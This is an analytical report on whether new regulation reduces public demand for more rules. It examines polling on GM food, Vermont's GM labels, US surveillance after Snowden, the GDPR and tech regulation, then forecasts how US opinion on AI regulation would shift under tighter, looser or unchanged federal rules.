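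Opponents and supporters of GM food differed most on whether it was safe. By then the EU had been assessing the risks of each product for years, but the European Commission report suggests that the public did not consider those assessments valid. This is slightly odd, given that trust was rising. Perhaps people trusted regulators to keep GM food away from them, and would have trusted them less if they had let it in.

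The strict rules were popular. In December 2001, three years into the halt, 86% of people in the EU's fifteen member states said GM foods should be introduced only if proven safe, according to The Scientist. That answer expresses an absolute preference, and the figure would probably have been high under almost any rules.

### Whether national bans hardened opinion

In 2010, support for GM food averaged 33% in the six EU countries that grew GM crops and 20% in the six that had banned them. The European Commission report says this might suggest a link between attitudes and policy, but it doesn't establish which came first.

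Figures for the older member states go back to 1996, before the bans, so they allow a rough check. Five of these states had bans in 2010: Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg. Average support there fell from 41% in 1996 to 18% in 2010. In Spain and Portugal, which grew GM crops, it fell from about 65% to 36%. The gap between the two groups therefore existed before the bans, and it narrowed from about 24 points to 18. Proportionally, support fell somewhat more in the countries with bans. On balance, governments seem to have banned GM crops where people already disliked them, and there is no clear sign that the bans added much to the dislike.

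Several European countries had long-standing moratoriums on animal-to-human transplants, yet by 2010, 58% of Europeans approved of them. This also suggests that a ban does not necessarily make people see a technology as dangerous permanently.

### Worry faded, but acceptance may not have grown

In later EU surveys, which asked about food safety in general, GM ingredients have become a minor worry. Biotechnology's supporters and opponents quote nearly the same figures but draw opposite conclusions. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, reports in *Europeans Now Less Skeptic About GMOs* (2020) that concern about GM ingredients fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, and interprets this as growing acceptance. GMWatch, which campaigns on the other side, discusses a fall from 66% in 2010 to the same 27% in *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*.

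The size of that fall is doubtful. In 2010, GM ingredients were the fourth-biggest worry, at 66%. In 2019 the biggest worry, antibiotic and hormone residues in meat, reached only 44%. Either Europeans had become much less worried about food in general, or the wording or format of the new survey produced lower numbers. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which commissioned the 2019 survey, had redesigned it, though EFSA's *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019) says some comparisons with earlier surveys are still useful.

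Rankings are more reliable than percentages here. Among food worries, GM ingredients fell from fourth place in 2010 to eighth out of fifteen in 2019. In EFSA's *Food Safety in the EU* (2025), they were not in the top five, and pesticide residues ranked first at 39%. Concern about GM organisms in the environment also fell, from 30% in 2005 to 19% in 2011, according to figures cited by ISAAA. Support for GM food fell over much the same years, so people seem to have cared less about the subject without liking GM food any better.

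GMWatch argues that people have stopped worrying about GM food because it has largely disappeared from shops. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products in the late 1990s, and others in Europe followed. Almost all the GM crops the EU uses now go into animal feed, where shoppers never see the label. GMWatch has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it fits the data up to 2010 better than growing acceptance does.

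It is also roughly what the thermostatic model predicts, since people who want no GM food and find almost none in the shops have little reason to ask for more rules. But worry is only a proxy for the answers to a repeated survey question on whether GM food is regulated too much or too little.

In 2015 the EU gave member states the right to refuse cultivation of GM crops on their territory. We can probably learn little about opinion from this change, because both it and the redesign came between the 2010 and 2019 surveys, and because it concerned farming more than what people could buy.

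### The EU loosens its rules in 2026

A better test will come from the EU's Regulation 2026/1388. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that the EU adopted it on 17 June 2026. The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, into two groups. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have checked that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules, which require risk assessment and authorisation. Crops engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't join the first group, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

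The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so nothing will change in shops before July 2028. Critics have already accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders, in a statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Well before the vote, GMWatch predicted that worry about "hidden GMOs" would grow if gene-edited food were sold without labels.

That prediction resembles the thermostatic one, but it could easily be wrong. In 2019 only 22% of Europeans had heard of genome editing, and shoppers can't react to an ingredient they don't know is there. The public's preference for apples with wild-apple genes also suggests that many people would accept the distinction the law makes. Pollsters should ask Europeans before July 2028, and again a few years later, whether the rules on gene-edited food are too strict, too loose or about right.

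### Vermont's labels

Researchers can't use European surveys to separate the effect of labels from everything else that happened at the time. The US state of Vermont provided a cleaner case by accident. It passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on GM food, which took effect on 1 July 2016. Later that month, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it. Vermont was the only state where such a requirement ever came into force, and labelled packages stayed on its shelves for months afterwards. The labels used plain wording, either "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced".

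Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used 7,871 responses from five survey dates to compare opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared. In the Vermont telephone surveys, people rated their view of GM organisms in the food supply from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose). The national survey was online and asked how concerned people were, also from 1 to 5, that GM food posed a health hazard in what they would eat over the next two weeks.

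These are different questions, so the levels aren't comparable. Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (rest after − rest before)

effect = (3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229) = −0.28

Opposition in Vermont fell by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, while concern elsewhere rose very slightly. The standard error is 0.06, so by the usual calculation a result this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Adjusting for age, education, party and other factors made almost no difference.

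The press release and the abstract lead with a larger figure, a 19% reduction in opposition. It comes from a model that allows separate trends for Vermont and the rest of the country, which gives an estimated effect of −0.59. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, so this estimate in effect includes a further rise that the labels are assumed to have prevented. Five survey dates are few for estimating a trend. The 19% is also calculated by dividing the fall by the level of opposition *after* labelling. Dividing by the level the model implies without labels gives 16%, and the simple estimate of −0.28 works out at about 7%.

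The individual surveys are more worrying for the result than the arithmetic.

| Survey | Vermont, opposition | Rest of the US, concern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The gap between Vermont and everywhere else was almost exactly the same in March 2017 as in March 2014. The effect comes from two surveys, one in March 2016, just before the labels, when opposition jumped, and one in November 2016, a few months after, when it dropped. Without the March 2016 survey the estimate shrinks to about −0.15, and without both it disappears. The approaching law may have alarmed Vermonters and the labels then reassured them, much as Stockholm's drivers were most hostile to the congestion charge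 just before it began. In that case the labels reversed a scare that the labelling debate had caused. One or both surveys may instead have been unusual for some other reason.

Vermont is a single case, so anything else that happened there in late 2016 would look like an effect of the labels. Kolodinsky and Lusk can rule out a referendum campaign, because legislators passed the law without a public vote. They also found that Vermonters were no more likely to have seen or sought information about genetic engineering after the labels than before. They mention this to show that publicity didn't cause the change, but it also gives reason to doubt that many shoppers noticed the labels, since more of them should then have reported seeing information.

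The study can't establish why labels would reassure people, but suggests that they give a sense of control. Lusk told Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers might see the label on a brand they already trusted and decide that GM ingredients must be fine.

The federal rule that replaced Vermont's became mandatory in 2022. It applies in every state at once, so researchers have no unlabelled state to use for comparison. To repeat the test, they would need to study another country or run an experiment in shops.

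### The argument that rules signal danger

Many scientific organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, opposed mandatory GM labels. A common objection is that most people know little about genetic engineering and will take the label itself as information. Governments usually require a notice on food because something in it might be harmful, so a shopper who sees "genetically engineered" on a packet may reasonably suppose that officials are worried. A ban should suggest this even more strongly. If this is right, regulation creates some of the fear that people then cite as a reason for regulation.

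Kolodinsky and Lusk describe the earlier evidence on this as mixed, and point out that all of it came from surveys and experiments with hypothetical labels. People in an experiment are more or less told to pay attention to an unfamiliar label, but in a supermarket they see it every week on the same box of cereal and nothing happens to them.

The European survey of 2010 slightly supports the signalling argument. Only 27% of people who gave an opinion thought "GM food" was safe for their family, but 37% thought apples with a gene from another species, which are also GM food, would be safe to eat. The description of the apples promised less pesticide, which probably explains part of the difference. The European Commission report also suggests that the term "GM food" may have become a stigma in its own right. A short label gives shoppers that term without a description like the one given for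 the apples.

Still, the evidence from real rules mostly contradicts the strong version of the argument. None of the study's estimates showed Vermont's labels making people more hostile, and the survey-by-survey figures suggest little lasting change in either direction. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) quotes the conclusion that this concern about labels is "likely misplaced". That seems fair for a plain disclosure on familiar products, but extending it to a warning-like label or a ban would be rash.

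GM labels may have affected companies more than shoppers. European food makers mostly avoided GM ingredients, so few of their customers got used to seeing a GM label on food they liked. Rules can therefore preserve opposition without frightening anyone, by preventing experiences that might have changed people's minds.

### Labels on AI

Kolodinsky and Lusk did not ask Vermonters whether they wanted more rules, and someone the label made more comfortable with GM food might still have wanted pesticide labels. Similarly, a law requiring labels on chatbots and AI-made images might make Americans more favorable towards AI without reducing how much regulation they want. Or they might feel that labels had dealt with the problem and stop asking for more regulation, even if they disliked AI as much as before.

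AI labels also give people a different kind of information from GM labels. A GM label appears on food that tastes the same as before. Viewers learn from a label on a photograph of a politician that the event may never have happened, and customers learn from a label on a customer-service chat that they aren't talking to a person. Some people will be glad to know but annoyed by what they learn. I expect reactions to depend heavily on the use, as they did for biotechnology, where answers to one general question hid enthusiasm for medicines and hostility to food.

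Companies' reactions to labels could matter as much as the public's. Food makers could avoid a GM label by changing an ingredient, and some advertisers and publishers could avoid an AI label by going back to human illustrators. If enough of them did, people would see less AI and might worry less about it without having accepted it. But AI is already in so many products that labels may appear on a large share of what people read and watch. Europe's experience with GM food would then be a poor guide, because Europeans rarely saw the label.

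When a state is about to require AI labels, pollsters could improve on the Vermont study by asking people inside and outside the state the same questions, starting at least a year ahead so that one odd survey could not decide the result. They should also ask whether people have noticed any labels and whether they want more regulation, which GM food researchers seldom asked.

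## Privacy and surveillance: opinion after new laws and new powers

Researchers on GM food seldom asked whether people wanted more or fewer rules, but American pollsters have repeatedly asked a similar question about counter-terrorism. From 2004 to 2016, Pew Research Center asked people whether they were more concerned that the government's anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting the average person's civil liberties or that they had not gone far enough to protect the country.

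In this section, more policy means more power for the government, not more rules for companies. On the thermostatic view, new powers should lead more people to answer "too far", and new limits on those powers should lead more to answer "not far enough". The table gives selected readings from Pew Research Center's *Late August 2016 Survey Final Topline* (2016). Net support for going further is the share answering "not far enough" minus the share answering "too far".

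| Survey | Too far | Not far enough | Net support for going further | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 29% | 49% | +20 | |
| October 2005 | 34% | 48% | +14 | |
| January 2006 | 33% | 46% | +13 | Press reveals wiretapping without warrants |
| August 2006 | 26% | 55% | +29 | British police break up a plot to bomb airliners |
| November 2009 | 36% | 40% | +4 | |
| January 2010 | 27% | 58% | +31 | Failed Christmas Day bombing of an airliner |
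| October 2010 | 32% | 47% | +15 | |
| July 2013 | 47% | 35% | −12 | Snowden disclosures |
| November 2013 | 44% | 39% | −5 | |
| September 2014 | 35% | 50% | +15 | Rise of the Islamic State group (ISIS) |
| January 2015 | 37% | 49% | +12 | |
| December 2015 | 28% | 56% | +28 | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino |
| April 2016 | 35% | 50% | +15 | |

The question is an imperfect measure of relative preference. Someone could believe both that the government reads too many emails and that it guards airports badly, but was asked to choose one concern. Pew offered no middle answer, though between 8% and 13% of people volunteered one.

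CBS News did offer a middle answer in its question about privacy. In February 2014, 45% said the government had gone too far, 10% not far enough and 42% that the balance was about right, according to PollingReport, a website that collects polls. By March 2016 the figures were 26%, 26% and 40%. Net support for going further rose from −35 to zero, while the share who thought the balance was about right hardly changed. Pew also found a large move towards security over those years, but in spring 2016 it found far more people on the side of going further, while CBS found an even split between the two sides.

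### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). They showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The government had held these powers for years, so policy had not changed that month, but people now knew more about it.

The disclosures are therefore a useful test of whether people respond to the policy they know about. By July, 49% of Americans had heard a lot about the surveillance and 12% had heard nothing, according to Pew Research Center (2013). For the first time since Pew began asking, more people thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far than thought they had not gone far enough. The thermostatic model predicts this response when people discover that they have more of a policy than they thought.

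The size of the effect is harder to establish. Net support for going further was 27 points lower in July 2013 than in Pew's previous survey, in October 2010. Some of that fall may have come before the first Snowden stories, perhaps after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. CBS polled within days of those stories and found 36% answering "too far", which rose to 45% over the next eight months. That 9-point rise leaves out any reaction before the first poll, so the full effect was probably larger.

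An earlier disclosure had no visible effect on opinion. Pew's figures were almost identical in October 2005 and January 2006, although the press revealed in December 2005 that the Bush administration had been wiretapping some calls without warrants. Party may be part of the reason. In 2006 most Democrats thought the media should report on secret anti-terrorism programmes and most Republicans thought they should not, according to Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program*. Between 2010 and 2013 the share answering "too far" rose from 25% to 43% among Republicans and from 33% to 42% among Democrats, which left the parties almost level. A disclosure that embarrasses a president may move the whole public only if some of his supporters object to the same thing as his opponents.

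Even in July 2013, Pew found that 50% of Americans approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data and 44% disapproved. Among people who thought the government had listened to their calls or read their emails, 40% still approved. So the public leaned towards saying that policy in general had gone "too far", but also leaned in favour of the programme that had caused the uproar.

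### Attacks moved opinion quickly, and the effect faded

Threats caused the other large shifts in opinion. Net support for going further rose 27 points in the two months to January 2010, after a man failed to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. By October it had fallen 16 points. It reached +28 after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, then fell to +15 within four months.

In late 2015, 29% of Americans named terrorism, national security or ISIS as the country's most important problem, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of Government’s Handling of Terrorism Fall to Post-9/11 Low* (2015). Over the same period, the share who thought the government was doing well at reducing the threat of terrorism fell from 72% to 46%. People who answered "not far enough" may therefore have been criticising the government's performance as much as asking for new powers.

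NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal* asked people whether the government would go too far or not far enough in monitoring potential terrorists. Net support for going further was +15 in December 2015, +3 in March 2016 and +15 again in June, after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub. Changes in policy can't easily explain these swings, because policy did not change direction twice in those six months.

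Public opinion sometimes takes time to react. *Wait and see?*, a study of attitudes after terrorist attacks, found that less educated people's views barely moved in the very short run, but then shifted towards restrictive policies. College graduates' views did not change. The delay suggests that people were responding to politicians and the media as well as to the attack. A pollster who compared only the days before and after an AI accident could miss much of its effect.

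### Limits on surveillance that few people noticed

After the Snowden disclosures, the government restricted its own surveillance powers, which allows a test of how opinion responds when policy moves in the other direction. In January 2014 President Obama announced changes to the NSA's data collection. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the agency's bulk collection of telephone records. If opinion had reacted to these limits as it had to the disclosures, more people should have said that policy did not go far enough.

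Support for going further did grow, but too early for the law to be the cause. Net support had returned to its October 2010 level by September 2014, nine months before Congress passed the Act. Pew Research Center's *15 Years After 9/11, a Sharp Partisan Divide on Ability of Terrorists* (2016) links the shift to the emergence of ISIS and to terrorist attacks in the United States. After the Act, net support rose with the attacks of late 2015 and then returned to +15 in April 2016, the same as in September 2014, so these figures show no lasting effect of the law.

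Obama's changes had little chance of moving opinion because half of Americans had heard nothing about them and another 41% had heard only a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama’s NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). Six months earlier, 49% had heard a lot about the surveillance itself. Pew began its survey before Obama spoke, which somewhat lowered the share who had heard about the changes, but the gap is still large. People seem much more likely to hear that a government has been abusing a power than that it has given some of it up.

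Few of the people who had heard about the changes thought they would protect privacy better or make it harder for the government to fight terrorism. So in the thermostatic equation, a new rule can reduce people's demand for other rules only if they know about it and believe it will have an effect.

Experts disagreed about the reforms too. *The Snowden disclosures 10 years on*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that critics thought the USA Freedom Act did not go far enough, while others praised its balance. By one count, officials had fully or partly carried out all 22 recommendations that a federal privacy board issued between 2014 and 2018. In a March 2018 Monmouth University poll, 82% still said that the government monitored or spied on American citizens.

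The longer record contains one hint of thermostatic opinion. In 2011 nearly two-thirds of Americans were willing to give up some rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, but by 2015 only just over half were, according to AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021). That question comes closer to measuring an absolute preference. Pew's net support was +15 in both October 2010 and April 2016. If people wanted less surveillance than before and the government was doing less of it, the two changes could have cancelled out in Pew's figures. But so few people noticed the limits on surveillance that the identical figures may well be a coincidence.

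### A new president moved opinion more than the reforms had

In September 2016, 32% of likely voters told Quinnipiac University that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far. In early February 2017, two weeks after Donald Trump took office, 49% of registered voters said so. This shift was larger than any visible effect of the USA Freedom Act.

Trump had just suspended refugee admissions and travel from seven countries, so voters may have been reacting to policy, but the two parties reacted differently. In Pew's survey of late summer 2016, 68% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said policy did not go far enough. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *American Voters Oppose Trump Immigration Ban* (2017), the shares were 72% and 17%. Even allowing for the change of pollster, nearly all the movement came from Democrats. If voters had simply been reacting to tougher policy, it should have satisfied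 some Republicans too.

The implied thermostat, in which people judge policy by the president's party, explains the Democrats' reaction, but it explains the previous handover less well. When Obama replaced Bush, anyone who expected a Democrat to be softer on terrorism should have become more likely to answer "not far enough". Instead, net support for going further fell from +11 in February 2008 to +4 in November 2009. Trump had stated his plans unusually clearly, which may have mattered more than his party.

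### European opinion after the GDPR

Commercial privacy is a closer parallel to AI regulation because its rules restrict companies. The early polling record is long but awkward to use. Alan Westin, a legal scholar, conducted more than thirty privacy surveys between 1978 and 2004, many with the polling firm Harris. He used three questions to sort people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". One asked whether existing laws and company practices gave reasonable protection, which is nearly a relative question. The others asked about consumers' control over their information and whether businesses handled it properly.

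A test of the thermostat needs the separate answers, which are hidden when they are combined. A fundamentalist who came to think the law was adequate would become a pragmatist, even if they valued privacy as much as ever. A fall in the number of fundamentalists could therefore mean that people cared less about privacy, trusted companies more or were satisfied with a new law.

The best-known case of tightening is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over the data that organisations hold about them, such as the right to see it and have it corrected, and let regulators impose heavy fines. Companies emailed so many notices about the law that most people were likely to notice it. By March 2019 more than two-thirds of Europeans had heard of it, according to Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019),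 a summary of the EU's own survey. By contrast, KPMG's global survey of AI found that only 17% of people knew of any AI law or policy in their country.

Fewer people knew the details. Only three in ten Europeans had heard of all their new rights, according to MLex's *Citizens still struggle to understand their rights a year after GDPR* (2019). But Bertelsmann Stiftung's *At least some in the EU know their digital rights* reports that the share who knew their country had a public data protection authority had grown by 20 points since 2015. A law can evidently become familiar to most of the public within a year if it reaches them directly.

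The GDPR did not end worry about personal data. Among people who felt they lacked complete control over the data they gave out online, 62% were concerned about that. About 65% of people who gave out data online felt they had at least some control over it. Neither figure measures demand for rules, since a person could worry about their data and still think the GDPR is strict enough.

Some habits did change in a way that fits satisfaction with the law. Europeans were 7 points less likely to read privacy statements than in 2015, and the share of social media users who had changed their privacy settings fell from 60% to 56%. Of those who did not read the statements in full, 17% said it was enough to see that a website had one. SensorsTechForum, a technology website, suggests that people may have handed some of their responsibility to the GDPR's enforcers. That would be a kind of thermostatic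 response in behaviour, with people doing less to protect themselves once the law offers protection. But they may equally have tired of the notices that the law produced.

Comparing countries would help to settle this. The GDPR applied everywhere in the EU at once, but most people in France and Italy had not heard of it, while awareness was among the highest in Sweden and the Netherlands. If the law satisfied people who knew about it, demand for stricter data rules should have fallen further in Sweden than in France after 2018. Testing this requires repeated surveys that ask people whether data protection law is too strict, too weak or about right, rather than how concerned they are.

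### Demand to regulate technology companies fell without a new law

Pew has asked Americans whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does now, less, or about the same. The results of the first three surveys below appear in *56% of Americans Support More Regulation of Technology Companies*, from NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. The later results come from Pew Research Center (2022) and *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024).

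| Survey | More regulation | Less regulation | Net support | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 51% | About 10% | About +41 | Trump |
| June 2020 | 47% | About 10% | About +37 | Trump |
| April 2021 | 56% | 9% | +47 | Biden |
| April 2022 | 44% | 20% | +24 | Biden |
| February 2024 | 51% | 16% | +35 | Biden |

Net support fell by 23 points in the year to April 2022, although Congress passed no major law on privacy or on the power of technology companies in that year. Biden's appointees at the Federal Trade Commission promised to be tougher on the industry, so people may have been reacting to expected rules that never came. A drop that size after a major AI law would look like proof that the public had reacted against the law, even though support can fall that much without one.

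The drop was steepest on the right. The share of conservative Republicans wanting more regulation fell from 59% to 35%, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* If they make up about a quarter of adults, they account for half of the 12-point fall in the national figure. The 2021 survey came three months after Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts, when many conservatives were furious with the companies. By the 2022 survey that anger may have cooled, and they may have liked the idea of Biden's officials supervising the internet even less. Elon Musk also agreed to buy Twitter on the day that survey began.

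Changes of government explain the series poorly. Demand rose 9 points between June 2020 and April 2021, as Biden replaced Trump, although a thermostatic response to the change of government would have lowered it. Demand fell over the next year, then rose 7 points by February 2024, with Biden still in office.

Over the whole six years, the share wanting more regulation ended exactly where it began, at 51%. That is roughly what the thermostatic equation gives when policy stands still and the wanted level has no lasting trend. Still, the share wanting less grew, so net support was a few points lower. Dissatisfaction with the companies did not follow the same course. In February 2024, 78% of Americans said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, up from 72% in 2020, as Pew Research Center (2024) found in a survey of 10,133 adults. Many people who think a company is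 too powerful evidently do not see regulation as the remedy. (YouGov's separate figures for the technology industry have risen since 2023, along with those for most other industries.)

California could provide a better test than the national figures. It passed a privacy law in June 2018, just after Pew's first survey, and the law took effect in January 2020, before the second. Californians gained rights to see and delete their data and to stop companies from selling it, while most Americans gained nothing similar. If the thermostatic view is right, demand for more regulation should have fallen further in California than elsewhere between the two surveys.

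Pew could check this with answers it already has. A survey of 5,000 adults, about the size of the one in 2022, would include around 600 Californians. By comparing two such surveys, Pew could detect a shift in California of about 6 points or more relative to the rest of the country, though weighting would raise that minimum somewhat. However, the question covers far more than privacy, and many Californians work for technology companies or know someone who does. If Pew found no such shift, Californians might not have noticed the law, or they might have noticed it and wanted more.

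### People who value privacy and give their data away

Many people tell pollsters that privacy matters to them and then hand over their data for a discount or a free app. A sceptic can conclude that demand for privacy rules is weak, since people will not accept even a small inconvenience to protect their privacy. Some evidence supports this. Westin's privacy categories did not correlate with what people said they would do in particular situations. Only 13% of Europeans read privacy statements in full. After Snowden's leaks, interest in privacy faded quickly even though newspapers kept covering the story.

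The reply is that people are resigned. They would like to keep their data private but think companies will get it whatever they do, so they see no point in adjusting their privacy settings. Someone whose employer, bank and children's school all require an online account gains little privacy by refusing one more. On this view, people give data away because they have few real choices, which may even increase their demand for rules, since a law can protect them in ways that individual refusal cannot.

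Other explanations fit the same behaviour. Valentino, Neuner and colleagues (2020) suspected that most citizens do not think government surveillance puts their own privacy at risk, in which case they would be neither resigned nor hypocritical. Cecere, Le Guel and Manant (2017) found that Europeans were less willing to trade personal data for free internet services after the Snowden disclosures than before. This suggests that people were not totally resigned, though other events between the surveys could have contributed to the change.

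Giving people an easy and effective way to refuse requests for their data would help distinguish the two accounts. Resigned people should use it in large numbers, while people who do not much care should ignore it. But neither result would measure demand for rules, since a person can refuse every request and still oppose new laws, or accept every request and still want the practice banned.

Resignation also makes a swing back harder to detect in polls. Someone who expects new rules to fail may say that regulation should stay about the same, as may someone who thinks the current rules work. A fall in demand for regulation after an ineffective AI law could therefore mean that people have given up. Pollsters could tell the two groups apart by asking those who answer "about the same" whether they think current rules protect them.

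## Forecasts under tighter, looser and unchanged AI rules

Over the next few years Congress could pass a binding law on advanced AI, remove state AI laws and put little in their place, or do neither. Each of the three views implies a forecast of net support in each case. The forecasts here are for YouGov's question about AI as one of many industries, on which net support was +74 in March 2026.

Actual bills may tighten some rules and loosen others. The House draft of June 2026, for example, paired federal duties on "catastrophic" risks with its three-year bar on state laws, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Voters might still see such a law as tighter regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, found that 16% would bar states from regulating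 AI, while half wanted states to regulate it only until Congress passes federal rules. "A binding federal law" here means one that adds duties most voters would recognise as new, even if it overrides some state laws.

### How fast demand has been rising

Net support rose from +48 in February 2023 to +74 in March 2026, or 26 points in 37 months:

26 ÷ 37 × 12 = 8.4 points a year

Most of the rise in demand for AI rules came early. After September 2024 the rise slowed to 7 points in 18 months, or 4.7 a year, while demand for regulating other industries grew just as fast. If that general trend ended, demand for AI rules might stop rising too. The yearly drift is therefore about 8 points in a high case, about 5 in a middle case and zero in a low case.

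Net support for more regulation can't rise by 8 points a year for long. At that rate it would reach +99 by March 2029, with almost nobody opposed, unsure or content with the current rules. If everyone now content with the rules came to want more, net support would still reach only +82. To go higher, some of those who are unsure or opposed would also have to change their minds.

Measuring the drift as a share of the distance left to +100 is therefore more realistic. That distance halved from 52 points in February 2023 to 26 in March 2026, shrinking by about 20% a year. Since September 2024 the rate has been about 15% a year. If policy has no effect, the high case now gives a rise of 5 points in the first year and 13 over three years. The middle case gives rises of 4 and 10 points.

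### How much a law would have to reduce demand

A forecaster cannot use Wlezien's coefficients here, because AI policy has no budget unit. A rougher method is to estimate how many people would stop asking for more:

fall in net support = share who hear of the law × share who want more × share of those people whom the law satisfies

Pollsters have directly measured only one of these, the share who want more regulation, at 79%. The AI Policy Institute's survey helps estimate the share satisfied. In that survey, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was building it under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included mandatory safeguards, a drop of about a third. The drop would probably be smaller for a real law, because voters would also have to believe that the law worked.

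The low case for awareness is 11%, the share of Americans who told KPMG they knew of any AI rules. The high case is 67%, roughly the share of Europeans who had heard of the GDPR a year after it took effect. The middle case is 30%, about midway between the share of Americans who had heard a lot about President Obama's limits on surveillance and the share who had heard a lot about the surveillance itself.

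- Low: 0.11 × 79 × ⅓ = 3 points
- Middle: 0.30 × 79 × ⅓ = 8 points
- High: 0.67 × 79 × ⅓ = 18 points

The next step is to combine the law's effect with the drift. If the law removes L points at the start and the drift then closes a share r of the remaining distance each year, net support after t years is:

N = 100 − (26 + L) × (1 − r)^t

In the middle case, the law lowers net support from +74 to +66, which is 34 points short of +100. Drift then closes 15% of the remaining gap each year. Net support is +71 after one year, 3 points lower than before the law, and +79 after three years, 5 points higher. The table gives the change from +74 after one year and then after three.

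| Yearly drift | Law removes 3 points | Law removes 8 points | Law removes 18 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3, then −3 | −8, then −8 | −18, then −18 |
| 15% of the distance | +1, then +8 | −3, then +5 | −11, then −1 |
| 20% of the distance | +3, then +11 | −1, then +9 | −9, then +3 |

For net support to be lower after a year, a law has to reduce it by about 5 points if support drifts upward at the middle rate, or 7 at the high rate. For it to be lower after three years, the reduction has to be about 16 or 25 points. A single law with no follow-up would therefore probably lower support temporarily, but not cause the sustained fall that "swing back" means. Even if the law removed 18 points, 61% of Americans would still want more regulation.

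### Forecasts for each path

The table uses the middle case throughout and gives changes in points from +74.

| Policy path | Thermostat | Policy feedback | Events and parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal law | −3 after one year, +5 after three. The law satisfies some people, then demand grows again. | −3 after one year, +3 to +8 after three. People have little experience of the law at first, then come to like or dislike it. | +4 after one year, +10 after three. Too few people notice the law for it to matter. |
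| State rules removed, little in their place | +5, then +11. A few people who were content start asking for more. | +4, then +10. Hardly anyone has lived with the state rules long enough to miss them. | +4, then +10. The fight matters only if party leaders make it a test of loyalty. |
| No large change | +4, then +10. Only the wanted level moves. | +4, then +10. The state laws are too obscure to change national opinion. | +4, then +10 on average, with large swings around accidents and elections. |

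The three-year range for feedback assumes that each unit of new regulation raises or lowers the amount people want by half a unit. If the law affected only frontier developers, most people would have no experience of it, and the feedback forecast would be close to the thermostat forecast of +5.

The views' forecasts differ clearly only if Congress passes a binding law. Removing state rules is a poor test because just 8% of Americans are content with the present rules, so few people could shift toward wanting more. If 30% of people are aware of a change and a third of those respond, the law would shift opinion by 8 points, but loosening would shift it by only 0.30 × 8 × ⅓ = 0.8 points. If demand for regulation barely rose after federal preemption, that would therefore be weak evidence against the thermostat. The share wanting *much* more regulation would be a better guide, because the 20%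 who now want somewhat more could still join it.

Even after a federal law passes, YouGov's question might not show whether the thermostat or the events view is right. Their forecasts differ by 7 points a year later, but the margin of error on a change between two surveys the size of the last one is about 8 points. If YouGov asked all 1,116 of its respondents the AI question instead of 683, the margin would fall to just over 6 points.

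If a well-publicised federal law passed, there is perhaps an even chance that net support would be lower a year later, and closer to a one-in-four chance that it would still be lower after three years. On any of the paths, the chance of a majority wanting less regulation within three years is perhaps one in fifty. These odds are judgements, not results of the formula. They allow for surprises like the 23-point fall in net support for regulating technology companies that Pew Research Center recorded in a single year without a major new law.

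### What would change the forecasts

**A party split** could lower net support more than any law in the table. In March 2026, YouGov found that net support for regulating AI was +83 among Democrats and +70 among both independents and Republicans. For firearms, it was +79 among Democrats but +9 among Republicans. If Republicans came to see AI regulation as they see gun regulation, their net support would fall by 61 points. They make up about a third of the public, so national net support would fall by about 20 points even if nobody else changed their mind.

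The parties have some incentive to split on AI regulation. Rasmussen Reports found in September that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, which gives them a reason to campaign on it. International agreements already divide the parties. In a May survey by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. But 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, only 6 points fewer than Democrats, so a domestic safety law might not divide the parties.

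**A serious accident** might add 5 to 10 points at most to net support for regulation, because support is already so high. The effect would be clearer in support for a ban. In June 2026, 21% of likely voters preferred a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, while 66% preferred mandatory safety standards, according to the AI Policy Institute. The share preferring a ban could easily double after a disaster.

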